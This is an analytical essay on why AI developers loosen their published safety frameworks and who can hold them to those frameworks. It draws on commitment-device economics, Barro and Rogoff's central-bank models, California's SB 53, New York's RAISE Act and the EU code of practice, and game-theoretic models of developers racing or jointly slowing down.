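In AI, competition could also put pressure on rivals. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that when one developer weakens its standards, others face market incentives to follow. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* similarly argued that if no company promises to show that its models are safe before releasing them, releasing them without such proof becomes standard practice in the industry.

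OpenAI's slowdown in August doesn't fit this prediction well. But the Hugging Face breach had probably changed the company's incentives by then, so the episode doesn't rule out a slower effect on what developers are willing to promise.

Regulators can lose time when companies revise their promises. A commenter in the same discussion recalled that in 2023 many people wanted governments to slow AI development by limiting the computing power companies could use in training. Others preferred to develop tests and conditional commitments first, and the commenter guessed that about 60% of the AI safety community's talent and money moved to such plans. If the commitments were never firm, some of those years were wasted. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no political appetite for limiting computing power anyway, so the lost opportunity may have been small.

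Thomas defends the experiment on other grounds. Precise thresholds worked badly, and he thinks it was better to learn this from a voluntary policy than from a law that would have been hard to repeal. Regulators can benefit from this lesson, but only if the developer is honest about why it changed course.

Another commenter pointed out that new laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. When a company rewrites its framework to no longer require stopping, its legal duty also weakens, without a vote by legislators.

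The public is harmed if the looser policy leads to an accident. This could be by far the largest cost of revising a promise, but it is also the least certain, because it depends on whether the old promise would have prevented anything. Karnofsky and his critics disagreed mainly about that question.

Because the developer bears only part of the total loss, it will tend to revise its promises too readily, even if its reputation suffers exactly as the model assumes. For example, if four rivals each lose 2, their combined loss of 8 is greater than the developer's own loss of 6.

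### Should every loosening carry a penalty?

Karnofsky objects to the way people reacted because he thinks it is bad to make companies afraid to make or admit mistakes and reluctant to change what isn't working. He wants people to judge each revision by whether the new policy is better, without assuming that loosening a commitment is wrong in itself. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every policy hard to change. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, since this revision took him about a year. He wants some friction, though somewhat less than that.

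Anthropic's old policy would have been much easier to defend if the company had treated it as a first draft from the beginning. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was what enforced the policy. Courts don't enforce voluntary promises, so if people stop getting angry when a company breaks one, nothing else holds the company to it. He accepts that the change may have been right, but thinks the company should still face that anger.

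A penalty on every loosening doesn't necessarily prevent good corrections. Suppose the developer loses 6 in trust whenever it revises a promise. In the original example, skipping the safeguard gains it only 4, so it keeps its promise. When new information raises the cost of the safeguard to 13, skipping it saves 11, so the developer revises the promise and accepts the penalty. Any penalty between 4 and 11 has this effect. Karnofsky's objection is strongest for small mistakes. If a badly written rule wastes only 3, the developer will put up with it indefinitely, and a long policy can contain many such rules.

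Judging each revision on its merits would avoid this waste, but only if outsiders could recognise the merits. Barro raised the same difficulty about flexible rules for central banks. People easily confuse a justified exception with cheating, and a policymaker will be inclined to blame high inflation on an emergency. He therefore preferred simple rules, with exceptions only for well-defined events such as major wars, even though this gives up some of the gains from flexibility. Outsiders face much the same problem when a developer relaxes a rule that was about to become burdensome, and they have good reason to be suspicious until they can see the evidence behind the change.

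Karnofsky's side has more support on how long the penalty should last. In the simplest version of Barro and Gordon's model, a longer punishment is always better, because nobody cheats and the punishment is never carried out. But if people sometimes mistake bad luck for cheating, they will punish innocent policymakers, so distrust should probably end after a while. The same applies to developers that revise a promise for good reasons.

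The penalty should also be heavier for concealment than for an open change. Otherwise critics will teach companies to drop commitments quietly, as 320 firms did with their climate targets. Mowshowitz makes this distinction when he criticises Anthropic, but newspapers and the wider public may not.

A company can also earn back trust by doing something expensive. Barro notes that governments tended to leave the gold standard during wars, and he thinks their return at the old exchange rate afterwards was probably important to the system's credibility. Anthropic's pause on general releases may be such a step, since it presumably costs the company revenue. In April Mowshowitz promised that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself, he would publicly admit he had been wrong.

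## Who can hold a developer to its published plan?

If a company loses little reputation by revising a promise, people who want to rely on the promise need somebody else to enforce it. Economists have tested outside enforcement with savers and smokers by having a bank hold their money until they did what they had planned. The arrangement helped, but most people who were offered it turned it down.

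### Do people want to be bound?

In a 2010 review of commitment devices, Gharad Bryan, Dean Karlan and Scott Nelson distinguished hard commitments, which carry a real economic penalty, from soft ones, whose penalty is mainly psychological. For example, a smoker can make a soft commitment by telling friends about a plan to quit, or a hard one by depositing money that is returned only if they quit.

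In the best-known test of locked savings, reported in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 current and former customers of a Philippine bank an account with a lock. Customers chose a date or a savings goal and could not withdraw their money until they reached it, except in an emergency they could document, for example with a hospital bill. The account paid no extra interest. Only 202 people, or 28%, opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group selected for the offer than in the comparison group.

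Four years later, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman described a harsher commitment contract, also in the Philippines. Smokers could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11% of the smokers accepted. Smokers who received the offer, whether or not they accepted it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than other smokers. If the whole effect came from the 11% who signed, it was about 27 points for them (3 ÷ 0.11). The effect persisted in a surprise test after a year.

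In two studies, fewer people signed up when they could lose their money than when they could only lose access to it for a while. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that harsher penalties put people off, and refusing can be sensible for someone who may need the money. But if companies behave at all similarly, few will choose to be tightly bound, and a pledge that nearly everyone signs probably doesn't bind them much. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, which carry no penalty.

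There is also reason to discount the pledges developers do make. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson's definition of a commitment device excludes arrangements people make to influence others. A developer publishes its frontier safety framework partly to win trust, so publishing one is weaker evidence of a wish for self-control than opening a locked account. In both experiments the bank kept the money, whereas a developer that writes, interprets and amends its own plan is more like a saver who can withdraw at any time.

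### Appointing someone stricter

A government can't easily deposit money with a bank as a guarantee that it won't create inflation. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested that it could instead appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. People expect lower inflation from this banker, so inflation falls without reducing employment on average. But Rogoff showed that the banker shouldn't care only about inflation, because such a banker would do nothing to soften unexpected shocks to the economy.

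A small version of his model, with invented numbers, illustrates the trade-off. Society's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between employment and society's target, which is 1 point above the natural level. Each point of surprise inflation raises employment by 1 point, and shocks raise or lower employment by 2 points with equal probability. The public forms its expectations before the shock, and the banker acts after it. The table leaves out a loss of 1 that no banker can avoid.

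| How much the banker minds inflation | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as society does | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Twice as much | 0.25 | 2.22 | 2.47 |
| Three times as much | 0.11 | 2.5 | 2.61 |
| Cares about nothing else | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In this model, the best central banker cares about twice as much about inflation as society does, but a banker who cares only about inflation is worse than not delegating at all. The equivalent for an AI developer is someone who worries more about accidents than its executives do but would still approve a release that was safe enough. This person also needs authority that the executives can't revoke when they disagree.

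### Trusts, committees and reviewers

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest to Rogoff's banker. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors and elect a majority of the company's board. Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy expanded the Trust's powers in April 2026. According to Anthropic, the Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company must get the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects and brief the Trust regularly.

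The Trust still has no veto over changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Trust, which could in time replace directors who voted for a change it disliked. That is a slow remedy when a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. The February rewrite followed the same procedure, so a board that the Trust had the power to shape approved removing the pause commitment. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees and directors judged independently and found Karnofsky's arguments convincing, or were no stricter than the executives.

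At OpenAI, the comparable body is the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would be able to halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it, so this power doesn't depend on what the Preparedness Framework requires at the time.

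The committee has less say over changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, the document OpenAI wrote for regulators. The company's legal department runs the revision process. OpenAI promises to present material updates to the committee, and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, "for oversight", but doesn't mention a vote.

Outside reviewers have information but no authority over the developer. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had a version of Anthropic's February report with five passages that the public version omitted, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and is in early discussions with other organisations. But when METR later disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold for automated research, the company was not obliged to act on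 the disagreement. OpenAI commits to less in writing, saying only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Can it block a revision? | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | No, the board only has to consult it | Elects most directors, approves reviewers and some Risk Reports |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI mentions oversight but no veto | Can halt a release |
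| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | No | Can disagree in public |
| OpenAI's outside experts | OpenAI, when it consults any | No | Can advise the Safety Advisory Group |

Each company has a body that could act as a strict banker on a particular release or report, but neither has clearly given anyone outside management the job of defending the text of its published plan. Directors can refuse a change, but they also answer for the company's commercial success.

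### What California requires

Legislators can penalize a developer for breaking a promise even if the press doesn't notice. California did this with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which has four requirements relevant to revising a published plan.

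- The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.
- It must review the framework at least once a year.
- If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, although the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

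The Act allows a developer to loosen its framework if it gives a reason, but no official has the job of deciding whether the reason is good. Saying that rivals have moved ahead would probably be enough.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act doesn't define "material modification". Anthropic called its 2025 change to a security footnote minor. If the law had been in force then, the company could have argued that it didn't have to justify the change, even though the standard no longer covered one class of thieves.

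The 30 days are also generous, since a company could apparently work under a weaker framework for a month before the public saw it. The Act doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

SB 53 is more useful against secret breaches. Staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may report violations to the state's attorney general, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Developers may not retaliate, and large ones must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on any investigation. In the earlier example of escape clauses, a company broke a rule secretly when it expected to get away with it. Doing so is riskier when employees can safely report the breach.

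Only the attorney general can sue, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Gallagher contrasts the fine with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year when she was writing in 2026. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. In terms of the earlier model, the fine is far below what a developer could gain by skipping a safeguard, so any real deterrent would have to come from the embarrassment of losing in court.

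### New York and the EU

New York's version, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires the same annual review and the same justification within 30 days, and it doesn't forbid loosening the framework either. Its content requirements are slightly stricter, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk topic.

The main difference is that New York is creating an office to administer the law. The office can write implementing rules and consider extra reporting requirements, including having developers send it their frameworks. A regulator that reads each new version could at least question the developer about the changes. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the state cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of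 $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed that amendment on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act goes further by imposing duties on the makers of the most capable models, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories. It lists xAI as having signed only the chapter on safety and security, and it doesn't list Meta.

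The chapter reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to explain in a changelog how and why it has updated its framework. The company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. At least once a year after a model's launch, it must also check whether it has followed its framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them.

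Two other measures restrict the content of a revision, and they are the closest any of the three regimes comes to setting a minimum standard for safeguards. A framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art", and a company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. A developer that removed most of its safeguards would struggle to meet either condition, even if it explained the change well.

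This minimum standard can change, though. If every leading developer loosens its framework, the state of the art may fall too, and each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. If one company publishes the weights of a powerful model, another company's duties can therefore shrink without any of the admissions that OpenAI's or Anthropic's escape clauses required.

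| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it forbid loosening? | No | No | Not directly, but the framework must stay state-of-the-art and the risk acceptable |
| What must a company disclose about a change? | New text and a justification within 30 days | New text and a justification within 30 days | Changelog, and an unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days |
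| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Code published July 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU can't fine a company simply for breaking the voluntary code, but a signatory that ignored it would lose its easiest way to show that it was obeying the law.

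By early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly fined a developer for breaking or weakening its framework. The lack of fines is weak evidence about whether companies are complying, because New York's law had not yet taken effect, California's was less than a year old, and the EU's power to fine was four months old. The most prominent complaint in California was the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied.

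### Do enforceable promises shrink?

A penalty for breaking a promise also gives a company a reason to promise less. Suppose a strict promise would earn a developer 2 more in trust than a vague one, but the developer sees a 30% chance that it will later want to break the strict promise. If the law adds a penalty of 5 for a breach, the expected loss is 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2, so the strict promise is still worthwhile. If the penalty is 10, the expected loss is 3, so the developer makes the vague promise instead.

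A company can do better still by putting a strict promise in a voluntary policy, which earns trust, and a vague one in the document that the law enforces. This only works if readers don't distinguish between the two documents.

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

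There are innocent reasons for keeping voluntary documents separate from the ones the law requires. The laws use their own definitions and cover topics that the voluntary documents don't, and a company may want to experiment with a policy without asking its lawyers about every sentence. But readers can compare the documents to see whether the voluntary ones promise more.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework describe the same extreme level of cyber ability in almost the same words, though the first calls it Critical and the second calls it Tier 3. The most important difference is that only the Preparedness Framework requires a halt at that level. The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't set separate safeguards for each tier, and it would not have required a halt when Astra approached the threshold.

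OpenAI describes the public text as a summary of the framework it maintains for the EU, and the code requires signatories to describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. The AI Office may therefore have a fuller version, while Californians have only the published one.

In other respects the governance framework is the stronger document. It covers manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI calls much of that work exploratory, and it contains no exception for cases where rivals are careless. If OpenAI's yearly assessment for the EU finds that it hasn't followed the framework, it has to write a plan to correct the problem.

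The gap between Anthropic's legal compliance framework and its voluntary policy narrowed within two months. Gallagher argues that the compliance framework was much thinner, because it defined levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. At the time, the voluntary policy still contained the promise to pause. The February rewrite removed that promise, which brought the voluntary policy closer to the compliance framework. The compliance framework is now broader in one respect, since it covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, which Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy.

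When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it wrote that the law, SB 53, ensured that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That was true of the transparency practices it was referring to, which the law had made compulsory. Anthropic then abandoned its pause commitment and published an explanation. Its duties under SB 53 had probably never included that commitment, which was in the voluntary document.

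The prediction that enforceable promises shrink is only partly right. The companies kept their most demanding promises out of the documents they wrote to comply with the law, but neither appears to have cut its voluntary policy to escape the law. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite in early 2025, months before California passed SB 53, and a fine of $1 million is too small to explain much. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and three months later OpenAI named a different document as its framework under California law. A similar complaint would now be harder to bring, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

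SB 53 might make it possible to hold a developer to a voluntary policy. The Act defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary policy seems to fit that description. The Act also forbids a developer from making misleading statements, in any setting, about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could openly drop its voluntary policy, but it would seem to be taking a legal risk if it claimed to follow the policy while ignoring it. Courts have yet to settle either point.

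### Who should write the minimum?

Outside audits would help when developers break their commitments, but would help less when the commitments require little. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own protocols, but the final Act has no such requirement. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company had written one that was easy to follow.

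She would rather have someone other than the developer write the standards, as in American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. She also reports the opposing view of policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards and that SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength.

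*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise between these positions. Specific rules go out of date and broad principles cost more to enforce, so the paper recommends starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. In the meantime, it recommends that regulators and outside experts closely oversee how companies apply the principles, and that governments urgently build the capacity for this oversight.

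California adopted the flexibility without much of the oversight. The EU has more of both, but it is unclear whether it has the capacity for that oversight. After finishing their work in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that the AI Office needed many more technical staff and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. The AI Office has to read the changelogs and decide whether a framework is still state-of-the-art, which it can only do well if its staff understand the models about as well as the developers do.

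## Can a developer bind itself when its rivals do not?

A regulator can hold one developer to its published plan, but no regulator yet makes all the leading developers hold back together. A company that promises to stop therefore has to consider what its rivals will do while it waits. Game theorists model such situations with small payoff tables, and two of the best-known lead to opposite conclusions about whether a one-sided promise helps.

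### Two games

Suppose developers A and B each have a powerful new model. Each can hold it back until its safeguards are ready, or go ahead now. The payoffs are invented, and each cell gives A's first and B's second. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A goes ahead | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by going ahead and 4 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 2 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. A does better by going ahead in both cases, and the same is true of B. Both therefore go ahead and get 2 each, when they would have got 4 each if both had held back.

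Now suppose A binds itself to hold back and B believes it completely. B gets 4 if it also holds back and 5 if it goes ahead, so it goes ahead and A gets 0. Being believed makes A worse off, because B now knows that it will have the market to itself.

In an assurance game, the only difference is that going ahead alone is worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because a developer that hurries expects losses from an accident.

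| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A goes ahead | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer now prefers to hold back if the other does, but mistrust can still lead both to go ahead. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to A and going ahead is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. If each developer is 60% sure that the other will hold back, both go ahead, even though each would be better off if both held back. A believable promise by A to hold back solves this, because B then compares 4 with 3 and holds back too.

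A conditional promise can work even in the prisoner's dilemma. If A will hold back only as long as B does, B chooses between 4 for joint restraint and 2 for a race, so it holds back. But A must be able to see what B is doing and respond in time, and B must believe that A will keep its side even though A would get 5 by cheating.

### Which game are developers playing?

Karnofsky strongly doubts that the prisoner's dilemma fits. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity rather than a warning. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would exploit a one-sided pause too, so he is presumably making the stronger claim that these companies prefer a race to a joint pause. If B values joint restraint at 1 instead of 4, even A's conditional promise fails, because B prefers the 2 it gets from a race. Karnofsky doesn't name the companies, and he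 accepts that the situation could change.

Many people at the leading developers see more room for mutual restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 of them had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". They accepted that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", and asked the US government to back an international framework that could slow all developers.

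In September 2026 several chief executives seemed to agree that AI development should slow down. Amodei published an essay calling for this one Saturday morning, and by that evening Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all endorsed it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Others disagreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that every developer already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI, thought market forces were enough.

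The endorsements are weak evidence about which game describes the developers' situation. In both tables, a developer that goes ahead does better if its rival holds back, so even a company that intends to race has a reason to praise restraint. Zuckerberg's refusal is a little more informative, since it won Meta no goodwill from people worried about safety.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a tougher test by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, their calls would look like a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies already in front. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, so failing this test would be weak evidence of insincerity.

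Anthropic and OpenAI have each shown some restraint on their own. OpenAI paused some of its work in August and September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models' weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. A leader can therefore hold back for a while on its own, but probably not for the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required.

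The leader's position also affects how others hear its proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A joint slowdown would help preserve the leader's position, so a trailing company that took the dangers seriously could still reasonably object.

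Better evidence would come from how rivals act while one developer holds back to its own disadvantage. If they bring launches forward and recruit its staff, they are in a prisoner's dilemma or prefer racing outright. If they also slow down, without an accident of their own, the assurance game fits better. The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic don't settle this, because both companies were dealing with security incidents. The delay in pretraining is a cleaner test, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it, but he disclosed it only on 30 November.

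Another test is whether a developer will let outsiders check what it is doing. Inspections let a company promise to slow down on the condition that its rivals do too, so a company that would benefit from a joint slowdown should welcome them if its rivals also accept them, while one that prefers to race has good reason to refuse.

### Matching rivals downwards and upwards

OpenAI's clause on competitors is a conditional promise that lets the company loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless. Suppose three developers all had such a clause, and their safeguards stood at 10, 8 and 3 on some scale. The clause would let each developer fall to just above the level of the least protective one. The developers at 10 and 8 could both drop to 3.1 without breaking a promise, and the average would fall from 7 to about 3.1.

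A stricter clause might require each developer to stay above all its rivals. The developer at 10 could then fall only to 8.1 at first. But once the developer at 8 had fallen to 3.1, the one that started at 10 could fall to 3.2. If a newcomer arrived with safeguards at 1, the process would start again.

The damage would be greatest for accidents, because each company's model adds its own risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe accident is 1% for a company at level 10, 2% at level 8 and 8% at about level 3. If the two stricter companies drop to about level 3, the yearly chance that at least one of the three has an accident rises from about 11% to about 22%. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk should prevent this, if the company applies it strictly. But a company that loosened its safeguards a little at a time might never judge that any single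 step meaningfully increased risk.

Anthropic's 2026 promise to match a competitor's better safeguards, where the cost is comparable, pushes safety standards up. If the developer at 8 had made this promise, it would have to try to reach 10. If all three had made it, they would all be aiming for 10, the level set by the most careful company.

The condition on cost could rule out much of this. If level 10 costs the leading developer 5 but would cost the next one 12, the promise doesn't apply. Filters and monitoring software may cost two companies about the same, but delaying a model probably costs a company with close rivals much more than it costs one with a comfortable lead. The promise is therefore likely to spread good techniques, but it probably won't lead other companies to adopt restraints such as delays.

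Whether a developer can bind itself also depends on what it knows about its rivals. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic has trouble learning how well its competitors protect their models, or even how capable their unreleased models are, so he opposed a stronger promise to pause unless Anthropic had evidence that its competitors were taking some precaution. He regards the policy's provisions about rivals as a statement of intentions and expects them to do little good or harm, because a real solution to the coordination problem would need a different mechanism. Still, he expects that if Anthropic found a convincing way to prevent catastrophic misalignment, it would publish the evidence or offer it to others privately. He thinks that if every developer did this, they would all face significant pressure.

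Companies sometimes match a rival's stronger safety commitment without having promised to. When Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, Altman said within hours that OpenAI would do the same. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Anthropic's evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

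Amodei believes such matching is common, and he encourages it by asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, since it justifies competing at the frontier, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce. It works only for practices that recruits can see and care about, and giving evaluators desks costs a developer far less than delaying a model.

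### Pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers that can choose whether to make a pledge and face a penalty only if they break it. Two developers race for a large prize over many rounds. A developer that takes precautions pays a small cost and moves at normal speed, while one that skips them moves faster but may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

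In the paper's main example, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is so large that costs and earnings along the way barely matter. Two careful developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. If only one skips precautions, it wins the whole prize 1.5 times as quickly, so its payoff is 1.5 times its chance of avoiding disaster, and its careful rival gets almost nothing. If both skip precautions, each gets half the payoff of a lone skipper.

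| Chance of disaster for a developer that skips precautions | Both careful | Skips alone | Both skip | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Both prefer a race |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.225 | Assurance game |

So the same race can be any of the three games, depending on how dangerous the shortcut is. This may explain much of the disagreement between the chief executives. An executive who thinks the risk is small will see no reason for a joint slowdown, while another who thinks it is large will want one and may be willing to slow down first. Two developers could also be playing different games against each other, since each acts on its own beliefs about the risk.

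Han and colleagues then let developers make a pledge to each other, which takes effect only if both agree. Some pledge and keep their word, some pledge and cheat, and some openly refuse. The most important type takes precautions with a partner that has also pledged, races against anyone that refuses, and punishes cheats. Punishment slows the cheat down, but it also slows the punisher. In one case the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher is now faster. In another, the punisher also loses a full point and stops, while the cheat continues at 0.5.

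The model repeats such races in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing best. When the risk is low, open refusers come to dominate. Pledgers that punish cheats dominate in at least the lower part of the middle range, and when the risk is high, most developers take precautions without any pledge. The alternative, punishing everyone who skips precautions, also reduces risk-taking at low risk, where the model treats speed as good for everybody. When punishing others sets the punisher back a lot, adding pledges produces more careful behaviour in the middle range than punishment alone, though some cheats survive. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

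These results support pledges with penalties, which most of the industry's promises lack. They also assume that each developer faces one rival at a time, that cheating comes to light, and that the penalty reliably slows the cheater, all of which favor pledges. The model's disasters harm only the developer that skipped precautions. With the speeds in the example, a one-in-five chance of disaster would be worth taking under the model, because the developers are better off on average and the calculation leaves out everyone else. If a disaster also killed people outside the company, letting developers refuse the pledge freely would be much harder to defend. There are also only a handful of leading AI developers, and they may not have time to learn by copying whoever survives.

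### Proposals for joint rules in 2026

A joint rule needs a trigger, a way to check that companies are obeying it and a penalty for those that don't. During 2026 developers moved from calling for a joint slowdown in general terms to suggesting triggers, but they made less progress on checks and penalties.

Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause in early June, and OpenAI followed within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reported that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. The employees' petition in July asked for much the same, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with its wording. But the signatories were individuals, so the petition did not bind their employers, and it relied on governments to build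 the system for checking and enforcement.

In September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would work for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. These would help governments and companies notice that a trigger had been reached, but an incident report doesn't oblige a rival to stop.

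Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on checking, proposing that every leading developer host outside evaluators to verify that it follows its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Besides testing finished models, the evaluators could watch how a company trains them, which is essential for checking a promise to train more slowly. They could publish their findings, which would be a mild penalty, but they couldn't stop a training run.

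After that, Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. He warned that some of this would be "legally challenging". Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a joint slowdown would look very similar to such an agreement. He asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could at least discuss safety. The EU abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004 and has had no equivalent since.

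Other executives suggested different people to do the checking. Hassabis had proposed a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Musk preferred competitors, because a rival given a week or two with a new model would have the skill to find problems and a motive to report them. However, rivals would also have a reason to exaggerate the problems they found. Microsoft's Satya Nadella liked the idea of evaluators inside companies, but objected to a few developers controlling the process.

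On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) summarised the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

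OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower scores. An outsider could measure it at little expense by running the model on text it had never seen. But a company can make a model much more dangerous by having it practice tasks or giving it better tools, without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss much of what alarmed people in the summer. Developers would also have to use the same test text and scoring method for their numbers to be comparable.

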